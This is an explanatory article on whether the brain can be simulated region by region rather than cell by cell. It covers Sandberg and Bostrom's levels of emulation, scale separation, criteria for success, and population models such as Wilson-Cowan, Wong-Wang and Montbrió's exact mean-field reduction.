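# Simulating the human brain by regions instead of cells: whether it can work and what it implies for human-level machine intelligence

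## What does it mean to simulate a brain by regions, and what would count as success?

A region-level brain simulation models a whole brain as a set of areas, or large populations of cells, instead of individual cells. It represents each part with either a few equations for its average activity or a program that performs the function researchers attribute to it, and it links the parts using a map of long-range connections. Both this approach and simulating each neuron separately come up in discussions of whole-brain emulation, a proposal to build a computer model of an entire brain that is detailed enough to behave as the original would.

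Some people want to use regional brain models to predict what a brain scanner will record. Others want to build a machine with the general abilities of a human, and a few hope to copy a particular person, including their memories. A regional model could serve one of these goals well and be useless for another, so it helps to establish early what each one requires.

### Cells, areas and two kinds of map

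Neurons are the cells that carry the brain's fast signals, mostly as brief electrical pulses called spikes. The usual count for a human is 86 billion, though Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argued that the true number is uncertain, with estimates from 61 to 99 billion. On the usual count, about 16 billion neurons are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet, and 69 billion are in the cerebellum, at the back of the head. Synapses are the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, put their number between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion; the most precise estimate, 164 trillion, covers only the neocortex, which is most of the cortex. Glia, the brain's other main class of cell, support neurons and regulate their surroundings. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review,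 gives 84 billion non-neuronal cells, most of them glia.

Brain areas are stretches of tissue that differ from their neighbours in structure, connections or function. Researchers don't agree on how many there are. In their influential roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) guessed that there are 100 to 1,000 functional modules and used 100,000 regions for a finer division.

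A connectome is a map of the brain's connections. It can be regional, recording how strongly areas connect to one another, or synaptic, recording every synapse between individual neurons. By Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates, a regional map with 10 million connections would take about 30 megabytes to store, while a model of every neuron and synapse would take about 8,000 terabytes, over 200 million times as much. This difference in size explains much of the appeal of regional models and much of the suspicion about them.

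### Simulation and emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguished simulation from emulation, although the two words mean nearly the same thing in everyday use. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results, whatever happens inside the model. An emulation gets those results by reproducing the system's internal causal dynamics at some suitable level of description.

They also gave a stricter version. Suppose a system has a state *x* that changes by a rule *f* under inputs *I*, so that *x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)), and produces outputs *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*)). A model has its own state *X* and rules *F* and *G*. The model simulates the system if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, when it starts from a matching state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the system if its states also match the system's states one to one, and *F* is the same rule as *f* when states are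 translated by that match.

Taken literally, this test is too strict for any brain. Even a network of three neurons can be chaotic, so tiny differences at the start grow until two copies behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggested a softer test, in which the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own noise. Such a model would diverge from the original over time but still behave in a way the original could have.

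Zanichelli and his co-authors adopt the same distinction and illustrate it with a large language model trained on one person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions. But if it is asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to work out the state of the writer's brain, so countless different brains could have produced the same text.

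The same worry applies to a region-level model fitted to brain scans. Its state may consist of a few thousand numbers, which can't be mapped one-to-one onto the states of 86 billion neurons, so the model simulates the cells rather than emulating them. It could still emulate the brain at a coarser level, but only if that level has causal dynamics of its own to reproduce.

### Eleven levels of detail

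To compare proposals, Sandberg and Bostrom adapted a scale from the neuroscientist John Fiala. It runs from abstract modules down to quantum physics, and each level generally adds detail to the one before. The table gives their rough figures for a human brain, including their question marks.

| Level | What the model represents | Kind of model | Parts or variables | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
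| 1 | Modules that process information | Region-level | 100–1,000? | ? |
| 2 | Brain regions and their connections | Region-level | 10⁵ regions, 10⁷ connections | ? |
| 3 | Average activity of neuron populations | Region-level | 10⁸ populations, 10¹³ connections | 10¹⁵ |
| 4 | Spiking neurons and changing synapses | Cellular | 10¹¹ neurons, 10¹⁵ connections | 10¹⁸ |
| 5 | Voltages and currents in segments of each neuron | Cellular | 10¹⁶ | 10²² |
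| 6 | Concentrations of metabolites and transmitters | Molecular | 10¹⁸ | 10²⁵ |
| 7 | Protein concentrations and gene expression | Molecular | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁶ |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | Molecular | 10²⁰ | 10²⁷ |
| 9 | Positions of complexes inside the cell | Molecular | 10²¹ | 10³⁰ |
| 10 | Single molecules | Molecular | 10²⁵ | 10⁴³ |
| 11 | Quantum interactions | Molecular | up to 10²⁶ atoms | ? |

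Levels 1 to 3 are the region-level proposal, though level 3 is borderline. It allows for 100 million populations of roughly a thousand neurons each, which is far finer than a map of brain areas, and its definition also includes models that track the average firing of single neurons. Here, a level 3 model counts as region-level only if its smallest unit is a population.

The computing bill rises towards the fine end because the parts multiply, each part takes more arithmetic, and the model has to advance in shorter steps. At level 3 the estimate is 10¹³ connections, one operation for each, a hundred times a second. At level 5 it is 10¹⁵ segments, a thousand operations for each, ten thousand times a second, and the total is ten million times larger. These are order-of-magnitude guesses and should be read as such. (The figure for level 4 does not even match its own ingredients, which multiply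 to 10¹⁹.)

Coarser simulations require more understanding of how the brain works. A simulation at the level of molecules needs enormous quantities of simple data, such as the molecules' types and positions, but the basic mechanics is well understood. A simulation by regions needs little data, but each item is hard to get because the modeller has to know what a region does with its inputs. Sandberg and Bostrom expected the functions of brain areas to be "exceedingly multifaceted".

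Simulating regions instead of cells gives up much of the attraction of emulation, which is that it might work without a theory of the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesised that a complete database of low-level parts, with local rules for how each part changes from moment to moment, would be enough. If coherent oscillations matter for thought and arise from the properties of neurons, a correct model of the neurons will produce them even if nobody can explain why. They granted that in practice modellers would need some understanding, if only to know which data matter. In a region-level model, whatever the cells would have produced has to be added through theory or by fitting the model to recordings.

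Raw computing power stopped being the obstacle to coarse simulations some time ago. The Roadrunner supercomputer at Los Alamos ran at just over 10¹⁵ operations per second in May 2008, the same year the roadmap appeared, and that speed matches the roadmap's level 3 estimate. If regional models still fall short of a working brain, slow computers are unlikely to be the reason.

### Scale separation: the laser and the turbulent fluid

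Whether a coarse model can have the right causal dynamics depends on whether the system it models has scale separation. In such a system, one can predict the large-scale behaviour without tracking the small scale. Systems tend to have this property when their large-scale and small-scale processes differ by orders of magnitude in size, energy or speed.

Sandberg and Bostrom use the laser as an example of success. Vast numbers of atoms in a laser interact with an oscillating electromagnetic field, producing a modest number of laser modes, the patterns of light that the device can sustain. These modes grow and decay by their own rules, so a physicist can simulate them accurately without simulating the atoms. Computers are a second example, because a program's logic does not depend on the exact currents in the chip. *Updating the Roadmap to Whole Brain Emulation Part 5* (Carboncopies Foundation,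 2020) describes a Nintendo emulator on a PC, which must reproduce the console's operations on bits but can ignore the quality of its silicon.

Separating large scales from small ones fails in a turbulent fluid, because swirls of every size exchange energy with one another and there is no gap between large and small. Engineers can still predict useful averages, such as the drag on a wing, with approximate formulas tuned to measurements, but they can't predict the course of a particular flow this way. Sandberg and Bostrom's conclusion that large-scale prediction of turbulence is impossible without simulating the entire small scale is therefore too strong as a general statement. Similarly, a regional brain model might predict an average signal acceptably even if it could never reproduce the detailed course of events.

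In the notation from the definition of emulation, let *y* be the list of regional averages computed from the full cellular state *x*. A region-level model can have the right dynamics only if there is some rule *h* for which *y*(*t*+1) ≈ *h*(*I*, *y*(*t*)). The next averages must depend only on the present averages and the input, so two brains that match in both must have similar averages at the next step. If they diverge because the two people have learned different things, and the difference lies in synapses that the averages leave out, then no such rule exists for that piece of behaviour, though one may work well for others.

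Sandberg and Bostrom named several places where the brain might have a suitable cut-off. One is the single synapse, where a simple model of the effects on signals and connection strength might replace the detailed chemistry. Another is the step from individual molecules to concentrations. They also considered the cortical minicolumn, which *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*, a 2019 review, describes as chains of pyramidal neurons (the cortex's main excitatory cells) surrounded by inhibitory cells. A cut-off there would mean that only the activity of the group mattered, which Sandberg and Bostrom called "perhaps less likely".

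They gave no argument for that judgement when they made it, but their later discussion of neuron detail contains material for one. The branches of a single neuron seem to perform their own computations. Some synapses strengthen or weaken according to which of two spikes came first, with a precision of under five milliseconds. People also recognise images too quickly for the brain to average a neuron's firing rate over time. In each case, a detail of individual cells affects what the group does next, and reducing the group's activity to a single number loses that detail. Simplifying the synapses is a milder step because it keeps every neuron, every connection and the timing of every spike.

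Minicolumns are much smaller than brain areas, so a region-level model assumes a cut-off at a larger scale than the one Sandberg and Bostrom already doubted. That larger cut-off could still work even if the minicolumn one fails, since a system can be untidy at a middle scale and orderly above it. But they proposed no candidate above the minicolumn, so anyone who favours regional models has to supply one.

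They expected experiments to settle the matter. Researchers would build models of the same piece of brain at several resolutions, compare each with the real tissue, and see how much detail they could remove before the relevant function changed. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still called it a central, unresolved question which biological details a faithful emulation needs.

### Three standards of success

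Whether a brain model works depends on the criterion for success. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed a ranked set of criteria, three of which matter here.

A functional brain emulation produces a substantial range of the species' basic brain activity, such as the slow waves of deep sleep or the patterns of an awake brain. A species-generic emulation produces the full range of human behaviour and has the full human capacity to learn, but need not resemble any particular person. An individual emulation keeps most of one brain's memories and skills, and its activity is closer to that brain's than to any other's. One suggested test for an emulation of an individual animal is whether someone who knew the animal can recognise it. Another proposed test, for simple creatures, is to train a snail or an insect before scanning it and see whether the model still shows the trained response.

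These standards match only loosely the goals people have for regional models. A model can predict a scanner's signals and still fail even the functional test, which requires causal dynamics of the right general kind as well as a good fit. A machine can also have a great deal of human ability without being an emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom had a separate criterion for a system that can fill a social role, for instance by doing every task in some human job, but they set it aside, along with consciousness and personal identity, as hard to pin down. A system could fill such a role without resembling a brain. Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025), classed large language models as simulations with none of the brain's architecture, and noted that they had overtaken humans in many cognitive tasks. Human-level ability and species-generic emulation are therefore separate targets, and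 evidence that regional models cannot achieve such emulation does not show that they are useless for reaching human-level ability.

Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, favour checking an emulation with standard tests of both its network dynamics and its performance. This approach suits coarse models better than a list of required parts would, because passing the tests would justify what a model leaves out.

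### What the experts at Oxford thought

The roadmap grew out of a two-day workshop at Oxford in May 2007 and reports an informal poll of participants on how much detail whole-brain emulation would need. The consensus appeared to be levels 4 to 6, from spiking neurons down to the chemistry inside them. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others thought that early emulations might need parts of levels 8 and 9, although mature ones could run mostly at levels 4 and 5. Fiala thought that capturing what is specific to an individual brain takes at least level 4, and that capturing the full contribution of ion channels and proteins probably takes level 6 or finer. Others put the minimum for individual brains at level 5.

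This poll is weak evidence. Sandberg and Bostrom thanked thirteen participants by name, including neuroscientists, engineers, several philosophers and an economist, and people who attend a two-day discussion of brain emulation are not a random sample of experts. There is no record of the exact question or the number of answers. The poll also concerned whole-brain emulation, which for many participants probably meant copying a particular brain, so it provides little evidence about whether a coarser model could reproduce general human ability. At most, it shows that a minority of people sympathetic to brain emulation favored regional models.

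### The minimal brain emulation

A more recent standard excludes regional models. Zanichelli and colleagues introduced the term "minimal brain emulation" for the least that a model must have to count as an emulation. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), the website that accompanies their survey, lists the requirements. The model must cover approximately all neurons, follow an accurate connectome at the level of synapses, include a diversity of cell types, use at least point neurons (model neurons without spatial shape that add up their inputs and fire at a threshold), and operate on the timescale of spikes. The threshold for a "whole" brain is 95% of the neurons across 95% of the volume on the website, and 90% of the neurons in the survey.

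A region-level model fails three of these requirements by definition. Because it contains no individual neurons, it cannot include nearly all of the brain's neurons, use point neurons, or follow a synaptic connectome. It can partly meet the other two. It can capture some of the diversity of cell types in aggregate by using separate populations for excitatory and inhibitory cells, or for a larger number of types. It can also advance in steps of a millisecond, though it computes averages at each step instead of spikes.

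Schons's own standard for a "biologically faithful" emulation is even higher. It also requires neurons modeled in many segments, the growth and pruning of connections, interacting chemical systems that modulate whole circuits, and a virtual body. Neither a model of point neurons nor a regional model would meet this standard.

Neither standard measures performance. Zanichelli and his co-authors state that meeting the minimum does not make an emulation accurate, and by the same logic a model that misses it could still be accurate. The minimum is also in some tension with their definition of emulation, which lets the modeller choose the level of detail. The minimum fixes that level at the neuron, which assumes an answer to the question they call unresolved. Under this standard, a region-level model that learned, remembered and reasoned as people do would still count as a simulation rather than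 an emulation.

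## How does a region-level model replace millions of cells with a few equations?

Most region-level models of the whole brain are built in the same way. Population equations replace the cells in each region, and a connectome links the regions. A working model also needs delays, noise and a way to convert its activity into a predicted recording. Several rival versions of the population equations exist, based on different assumptions, but the rest of the model is much the same whichever version a modeller picks.

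### Building the model around the equations

The regions come from a brain atlas. A common choice, the Desikan-Killiany atlas, has 68 cortical regions, 34 in each hemisphere. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe, 2026), a review of how modellers derive region-level models, notes that "whole-brain" usually means whatever the regional connectome covers, which is mostly the cortex. Such a model leaves out the cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons, but each of the 68 regions still represents roughly 235 million neurons.

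The modeller then assigns population equations to every region. In the simplest models all regions have the same equations with the same parameters, and they differ only in their connections. Those connections come from diffusion imaging, a kind of MRI that traces bundles of nerve fibres from the movement of water along them. It gives an estimated strength *C*ₖⱼ and length *ℓ*ₖⱼ for the tract between each pair of regions. The input that region *k* gets from the rest of the brain is then

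*G* × Σⱼ *C*ₖⱼ *r*ⱼ(*t* − *ℓ*ₖⱼ/*v*)

where *r*ⱼ is the activity of region *j*, *v* is the speed of signals along the fibres, and *G* is a single number that scales all the connections together. The fraction *ℓ*ₖⱼ/*v* is the delay. At 5 metres per second, for example, a signal takes 20 milliseconds to cover a tract of 100 millimetres. Imaging does not measure *G*, so modellers usually choose it by fitting the model to recordings.

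Without noise, many of these models settle into a steady state, whereas a resting brain fluctuates all the time. Modellers therefore add a random input to each region, often an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, which varies randomly but keeps drifting back towards its average. This noise represents everything outside the model, and modellers must also choose its size.

So far the model produces only firing rates, which no scanner measures. Functional MRI (fMRI) detects changes in blood oxygen that lag behind neural activity by several seconds. To predict the fMRI signal, the modeller blurs each region's activity over time, using a curve that describes how blood flow responds, and samples the result at the scanner's rate. To predict EEG, which records voltages on the scalp, the modeller treats the active cells of a region as a small electrical dipole and calculates how its field spreads through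 brain, skull and skin. Bossard and colleagues warn against treating these conversions as neutral. The conversions have their own parameters and assumptions, so a prediction may fail because of the conversion rather than the brain model.

The Virtual Brain, a widely used simulator, packages these parts as separate modules: a connectome with weights and tract lengths, a local model for the regions, a coupling function, an integrator that advances the equations and can add noise, and "monitors" that compute the predicted signals. Users can replace one module and keep the others. Replacing the local model is a useful check in any such simulation. *Evolutionary shaping of human brain dynamics*, for instance, repeated its simulations with a different set of population equations to show that its results did not depend on the original choice.

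### The Wilson-Cowan equations

The best-known population equations come from Wilson and Cowan's 1972 paper, *Excitatory and Inhibitory Interactions in Localized Populations of Model Neurons*. They argued that perception and memory involve too many cells to study one at a time. They also thought it reasonable to assume that the connections between neighbouring cells are largely random. They compared this to a fluid that flows smoothly even though its molecules move at random, although a turbulent fluid would have suggested the opposite.

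Their population contains excitatory cells, which push other cells towards firing, and inhibitory cells, which hold them back. Without a few scaling constants, the equations are

*τ* d*E*/d*t* = −*E* + (1 − *ρE*) *S*ₑ(*c*₁*E* − *c*₂*I* + *P*)

*τ* d*I*/d*t* = −*I* + (1 − *ρI*) *S*ᵢ(*c*₃*E* − *c*₄*I* + *Q*)

*E* and *I* are the proportions of excitatory and inhibitory cells that fire per unit of time, measured from a low background level. The time constant *τ* sets how quickly the population responds. The term −*E* makes activity die away when nothing sustains it. The sum *c*₁*E* − *c*₂*I* + *P* is the average input to an excitatory cell. Here *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the average numbers of excitatory and inhibitory synapses per cell, and *P* is input from outside the population. Inhibitory cells have their own synapse numbers, *c*₃ and *c*₄, and their own outside input, *Q*. The factor (1 − *ρE*)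 is the share of cells free to fire, because a neuron cannot fire again after a spike for a millisecond or two (the refractory period, *ρ*).

The remaining term, *S*, is the response function, which summarizes thousands of cells in one curve. Suppose that every cell gets the same input *x* and fires if *x* exceeds its threshold. The proportion of cells that fire is the proportion whose thresholds lie below *x*. If most thresholds cluster around a typical value, this proportion rises slowly at first as *x* increases, then steeply, and levels off at 1, forming an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. Wilson and Cowan showed that the same shape arises if all cells have one threshold but different numbers of synapses. In both cases, the model represents the differences among cells only through the steepness of the curve. A population with two distinct cell types would have a curve with two steps.

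The derivation needs several assumptions. Connections must be random, and dense enough that some path probably links any two cells. Each cell must receive so many inputs that the average input is nearly the same for every cell. A cell's recent firing must be unrelated to how strongly its neighbours are exciting it now, which Wilson and Cowan admitted is not quite true. Nearby cells must also be largely interchangeable. Wilson and Cowan supported this last assumption by citing recordings by Mountcastle and by Hubel and Wiesel, in which many cells within a small volume of cortex responded almost identically to the same stimulus.

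Wilson and Cowan also averaged activity over a few milliseconds. Without this averaging, a one-population version of their model showed a damped oscillation before it reached the same final value. The oscillation's period was twice the refractory period, at most about 6 milliseconds. They dismissed it because its period hardly depends on the stimulus and so cannot carry information about it. Their argument is fair for this oscillation, but other events within a few milliseconds could still matter. For example, some synapses change according to spike order at about that precision.

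Sources disagree somewhat about how well founded the equations are. *Before and beyond the Wilson-Cowan equations* (2019) describes them as derived from first principles, and recounts how Feldman and Cowan later interpreted the response function as the average of single neurons' response functions. Bossard and colleagues call the model phenomenological because modellers choose the curve and the coupling strengths from the top down. Both descriptions seem right, since the derivation explains why the curve should be a sigmoid but does not give the parameter values for any real piece of cortex.

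Using the equations for a whole brain raises a further difficulty, because Wilson and Cowan wrote about cells in close proximity. *Virtual Brain Inference (VBI), a flexible and integrative toolkit* places their model at the level of a cortical microcolumn, whereas a whole-brain model applies the same pair of equations to a region of about 235 million neurons spread over many square centimetres. The equations have no term for size, so they run just as well at this scale, but the original argument for them no longer applies.

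### How one population can hold one bit

A single excitatory population is enough to show why these equations interest people who study memory. Leave out the inhibitory cells and the refractory factor, write *r* for the population's activity, and let the population excite itself with strength 8 against a threshold of 4:

*τ* d*r*/d*t* = −*r* + *S*(8*r* − 4), where *S*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

This *S* is the logistic function, a standard sigmoid. Wilson and Cowan used it to illustrate their response curve, and *Network Mechanisms Underlying the Regional Diversity of Variance and Time Scales* uses it for every region of a whole-brain model.

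Activity stops changing wherever *r* equals *S*(8*r* − 4). This happens at 0.5 and near 0.02 and 0.98. At 0.5 the input is zero, and *S*(0) is 0.5. At 0.02 the input is about −3.84, and the logistic function gives roughly 0.02. The 0.98 case follows by symmetry.

A state lasts if the activity returns to it after a small disturbance. If the activity rises slightly above 0.5, by an amount *δ*, the decay term grows by *δ*. The logistic curve has a slope of one quarter at its midpoint, so the self-excitation grows by 8 × ¼ × *δ*, or 2*δ*. This exceeds the growth in decay, so the activity moves further from 0.5, and the middle state is unstable. At the two outer states the curve is almost flat, so the self-excitation changes by only about 0.17*δ* and the activity returns. A population that starts below 0.5 therefore settles at 0.02, and one that starts above 0.5 settles at 0.98.

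An outside input can switch the population between the low and high states. Any steady input above about 1.07 eliminates the low state. With an input of 2, activity climbs from 0.02 past 0.5 in a little over two time constants, and if the input then stops, activity still rises to 0.98 and stays there. A strong enough inhibitory input switches the population back. The population can therefore store one bit, namely whether the input occurred, without any change in its synapses.

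This works only if the self-excitation is strong. If its strength is *w* and the threshold is *w*/2, the two outer states exist only when *w* is greater than 4. Even then, strong enough noise can flip the bit. The capacity is also tiny, since 68 such regions could hold at most 68 bits.

### Keeping the slow variable: Wong and Wang

Wilson and Cowan worked from general properties of neurons. In 2006, Wong and Wang, in *A Recurrent Network Mechanism of Time Integration in Perceptual Decisions*, started from a specific network of 2,000 spiking neurons and simplified it in stages. The network modelled part of a monkey's brain as the animal judges whether moving dots drift left or right. One group of excitatory neurons responds most strongly to leftward motion, another to rightward motion, and a third responds to both directions equally. The two selective groups compete by suppressing each other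 through inhibitory neurons.

Averaging over each of the four groups reduced the network to 11 variables, four for firing rates and seven for the state of the synapses. The effects of NMDA receptors, one of the two kinds of excitatory receptor in the model, last about 100 milliseconds. The other receptors, AMPA and GABA, act much faster, and the firing rates settle in about 2 milliseconds. Wong and Wang therefore kept the NMDA variables and assumed that everything faster reaches its steady value instantly.

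Two smaller approximations completed the reduction. Wong and Wang fixed the firing rate of the unselective group at 2 spikes per second, since it changes little. They also replaced the response curve of the inhibitory neurons with a straight line, which is nearly accurate over their usual range of 8 to 15 spikes per second. This let them remove the inhibitory group and put a direct negative link between the two selective groups. What remains is one equation for each:

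d*s*₁/d*t* = −*s*₁/*τ* + (1 − *s*₁) *γr*₁

d*s*₂/d*t* = −*s*₂/*τ* + (1 − *s*₂) *γr*₂

Here *s*₁ is the average fraction of open NMDA channels at the synapses of the first group, *τ* is the 100-millisecond decay time, and *γ* (0.641) sets how effectively firing opens the channels. The factor (1 − *s*₁) is there because only closed channels can open. The firing rate *r*₁ responds immediately to the current input, which combines excitation from *s*₁, inhibition from *s*₂, the visual stimulus and noise. A decision occurs when either group's firing rate reaches a threshold, such as 15 spikes per second.

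The model was meant to explain why such decisions take many hundreds of milliseconds when the slowest component lasts only 100. Feedback explains much of this. If a disturbance fades with time constant *τ* on its own, feedback that replaces a fraction *g* of what is lost lengthens the time constant to *τ*/(1 − *g*). With *g* at 0.9, a time constant of 100 milliseconds becomes one second. When Wong and Wang tried a version whose recurrent synapses had only the fast AMPA receptors, the decision times no longer resembled the monkeys'. So the closing time of one receptor affects behaviour, and a two-variable model can still include it.

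Averaging also removes the random fluctuations that the spiking network needs to help resolve close decisions, so Wong and Wang added a noise term and chose its size. They also adjusted the parameters slightly to match the monkeys' reaction times, which weakens that match as evidence for the reduction. The method suits circuits in which slow synapses dominate, but would fail where fast events affect slow ones in ways that the fast events' settled values don't capture. Deco and colleagues later linked 66 such regions through a connectome, and the model became a standard choice for simulating fMRI.

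### An exact reduction, and its conditions

The averaging described so far is approximate, but for one kind of network it can be exact. *Macroscopic description for networks of spiking neurons* (Montbrió, Pazó and Roxin, 2015) starts with quadratic integrate-and-fire neurons, a type of point neuron whose voltage *V* follows d*V*/d*t* = *V*² + input. Once *V* is high enough, the squared term drives it to infinity in a finite time. The modeller counts this as a spike and restarts *V* from minus infinity. Each neuron's input is the sum of its own fixed excitability, an outside current *I*(*t*) that all neurons share, and the population's firing rate times a coupling strength *J*.

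Two equations then describe the whole population:

d*r*/d*t* = *Δ*/*π* + 2*rv*

d*v*/d*t* = *v*² + *η̄* + *Jr* + *I*(*t*) − *π*²*r*²

The variables are the firing rate *r* and the mean voltage *v*. The excitabilities are centred on *η̄*, and *Δ* measures how widely they spread. In the rate equation, *Δ*/*π* is the contribution of that spread, and 2*rv* raises the rate when the mean voltage is positive and lowers it when the mean voltage is negative. The voltage equation resembles that of a single neuron, with an added term, −*π*²*r*², that replaces the reset by stopping the mean voltage from growing without limit.

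Two numbers are enough because the voltages of neurons with the same excitability follow a Lorentzian distribution, a bell-like curve with heavy tails that is fully specified by its centre and width. The centre is the mean voltage, and the width is *π* times the firing rate. As the activity changes, the curve moves and stretches but remains Lorentzian, so the two numbers continue to describe the entire distribution.

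The equations are exact when all of the following hold:

- The neurons are quadratic integrate-and-fire neurons.
- Their excitabilities also follow a Lorentzian distribution.
- Every neuron connects to every other with the same strength.
- The population is infinitely large.
- Synapses act instantly (in this two-equation version).

Montbrió and colleagues checked the equations against a simulation of 10,000 neurons, applying a current for 30 units of model time and then removing it. The equations closely reproduced the simulated rate and voltage, including the ringing that traditional rate models miss, which occurs when many neurons briefly fire together. The population started quiet and stayed active after the current stopped, so it too had stored a bit. With the settings of that test, the equations have stable steady rates of about 0.08 and 1.03 and an unstable one near 0.47.

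A faster, oscillating current made both the equations and the simulated neurons chaotic. They started from the same rate and voltage, but their activity soon diverged, although the overall patterns were similar. Even an exact reduction may therefore fail to predict a finite network's activity for long. This is a good reason to judge brain models by Sandberg and Bostrom's less strict test, which tolerates such divergence.

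This proof is probably the clearest demonstration that a network of spiking neurons can have scale separation, and its two equations are the kind of rule for averages that a region-level model requires. But it assumes that every neuron is linked to every other with equal strength, so the pattern of connections carries no information. In a brain the pattern does carry information, and the proof does not show how much a reduction would lose there.

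Researchers have relaxed some of the other conditions. *Exact mean-field models for spiking neural networks with adaptation* (2022) extends the approach to neurons that become less responsive as they keep firing. *Heterogeneous populations of quadratic integrate-and-fire neurons* (2024) handles excitabilities that follow a Gaussian or uniform distribution by letting the average input in the equations vary with the population's activity. According to Bossard and colleagues, other extensions add slower synapses, transmission delays and some conductance effects, but these low-dimensional reductions still apply mainly to the quadratic neuron and closely related models.

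### From a spiking circuit to 68 regions

Bossard and colleagues describe a longer route that is less elegant but includes more biology. Destexhe has helped to develop it since 2009, so the review is not an outside assessment, though it discusses the weak points openly. The route begins with a simulated circuit of 10,000 neurons, 80% excitatory and 20% inhibitory, with a 5% chance of a connection between any two. The excitatory neurons adapt, meaning they become harder to excite after they have been active.

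The modellers first work out a transfer function, which gives a neuron's steady firing rate for any combination of excitatory and inhibitory input rates. From these input rates, they calculate the neuron's mean voltage, the size of the voltage fluctuations and how long the fluctuations last, then estimate how often the voltage crosses the firing threshold. Real thresholds shift with recent voltage, so the modellers fit an effective threshold that depends on these three quantities. In tests on several model neurons, this raised the goodness of fit from about 85% to 99%.

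The next step is to derive the behaviour of a population from the response of one neuron. The model divides time into bins, which are 5 milliseconds long in one version and 20 in another. Within each bin, every neuron independently fires or stays silent, with a probability set by the transfer function. A master equation describes how the probability of each level of activity changes from bin to bin. Solving it in full would be laborious, so the modellers track only the averages and the covariances, which measure how strongly populations fluctuate and how far they fluctuate together.

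The model then needs a separate variable for adaptation. A 2018 version had none and did not reproduce the long dip in voltage that follows a strong stimulus in the spiking circuit. In 2019 Di Volo and colleagues added the population's average adaptation current, and the model produced a dip lasting hundreds of milliseconds, as the circuit does.

Finally, in 2025, Sacha and colleagues placed a copy of the local model in each of 68 cortical regions in The Virtual Brain. They dropped the covariances, which left an equation for the excitatory rate *ν* in each region:

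*T* d*ν*/d*t* = *F*(inputs, adaptation) − *ν*

where *T* is the length of a bin and *F* is the transfer function. This is Wilson and Cowan's scheme again, with decay on one side and a response curve on the other, except that the curve now comes from the properties of model cells. Each region has an excitatory rate, an inhibitory rate and an adaptation current, so 204 numbers describe the current activity of the entire cortex, apart from the noise and the recent history that the delays require. One evaluation of a region's equations takes about 232 arithmetic operations, however many neurons the region represents. The corresponding figure is about 60 for the Wong-Wang model and 30 for the exact equations of Montbrió and colleagues.

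The table sets out the price of each step, following the account of Bossard and colleagues.

| Step | What it assumes | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Single neuron to transfer function | Many weak, nearly independent inputs that change slowly | Timing of individual input spikes; detailed behaviour of ion channels |
| Transfer function to master equation | Identical neurons that fire independently, at most once per bin; no memory beyond the present state | Which cells fired, and when within the bin; the specific wiring; differences between cells |
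| Master equation to averages and covariances | Activity stays close to its average, away from tipping points | Finer features of the distribution, such as two separate peaks |
| Addition of adaptation | Adaptation changes slowly compared with a bin | Differences in adaptation between cells, and its fluctuations |
| One circuit to 68 regions | The same cell properties everywhere; only excitatory long-range links; noise from outside | Covariances within each region; regional specialisation |
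| Firing rates to fMRI | A standard response of the blood supply to excitatory activity | Fast changes in activity |

The derivation is best justified when neurons fire irregularly and out of step with one another. Modellers also use it for the slow waves of deep sleep and anaesthesia, in which populations of neurons switch on and off together. The resulting model can still agree with spiking simulations there, but the derivation doesn't guarantee it.

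The assumption that the cells are identical also looks doubtful. In 2016 Zerlaut and colleagues recorded from 30 neurons of one type in one layer of the mouse visual cortex. The cells differed in how excitable they were and in whether the size or the speed of voltage fluctuations affected them more. Bossard and colleagues suggest sorting such cells into a few subpopulations, which would add parameters that are hard to measure.

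### The covariance correction

While retracing the derivation, Bossard and colleagues found a mistake in the covariance equation, which El Boustani and Destexhe published in 2009 and later papers reused. The equation uses the average squared jump in activity from one state to the next. El Boustani and Destexhe calculated the squared jump for a population at its average activity, instead of averaging over all the states the population might be in. Because the squared jump depends on how far the population is from its average, their calculation left out a term as large as the ones it kept.

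The simplest example is a population with constant input and no feedback. Each update draws a fresh number of spikes, so the variance of the activity is the variance of that draw, *A*. The 2009 equation gives *A*/2. With feedback of strength *g*, the corrected variance is *A*/(1 − *g*²), whereas the 2009 equation gives *A*/[2(1 − *g*)]. The two nearly agree when feedback is strongly excitatory. When it is inhibitory (*g* negative), the 2009 value is a quarter of the corrected one at *g* = −0.5 and a twentieth at *g* = −0.9.

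The correction does not affect the 68-region model, because that model contains no covariances. It matters for predicting how much a population fluctuates, or how close it is to a sudden change of state. Bossard and colleagues tested the new equation against exact solutions of the master equation, but have not yet compared it with a spiking network. Earlier papers had reported reasonable agreement between spiking networks and models that used the old equation. Unless repeating those comparisons explains why the old equation agreed, such agreement seems to be a rather loose check on the individual steps.

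### Which facts about cells survive

A cellular property can survive averaging if it changes the population's average response. In the model of Sacha and colleagues, the decay times of excitatory and inhibitory synapses and the strength of adaptation remain adjustable parameters. To imitate the anaesthetic propofol, which prolongs inhibition, they lengthened the inhibitory decay time from 5 to 7 milliseconds. To imitate drugs such as ketamine, which block NMDA receptors, they shortened the excitatory decay time from 5 to 3.75 milliseconds. In both cases they also raised the adaptation parameter from 5 to 30 picoamperes, so the model's resulting behaviour cannot be attributed to the synaptic change alone.

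These parameters simplify the biology more than their names suggest. The model pools AMPA and NMDA receptors into one excitatory process, so a single decay time stands for both. Wong and Wang's equations keep the NMDA decay time but have no adaptation, and the basic equations of Montbrió and colleagues include neither. A modeller has to decide which cellular facts matter before choosing a reduction, because a model can't be used to study the effect of something its equations leave out.

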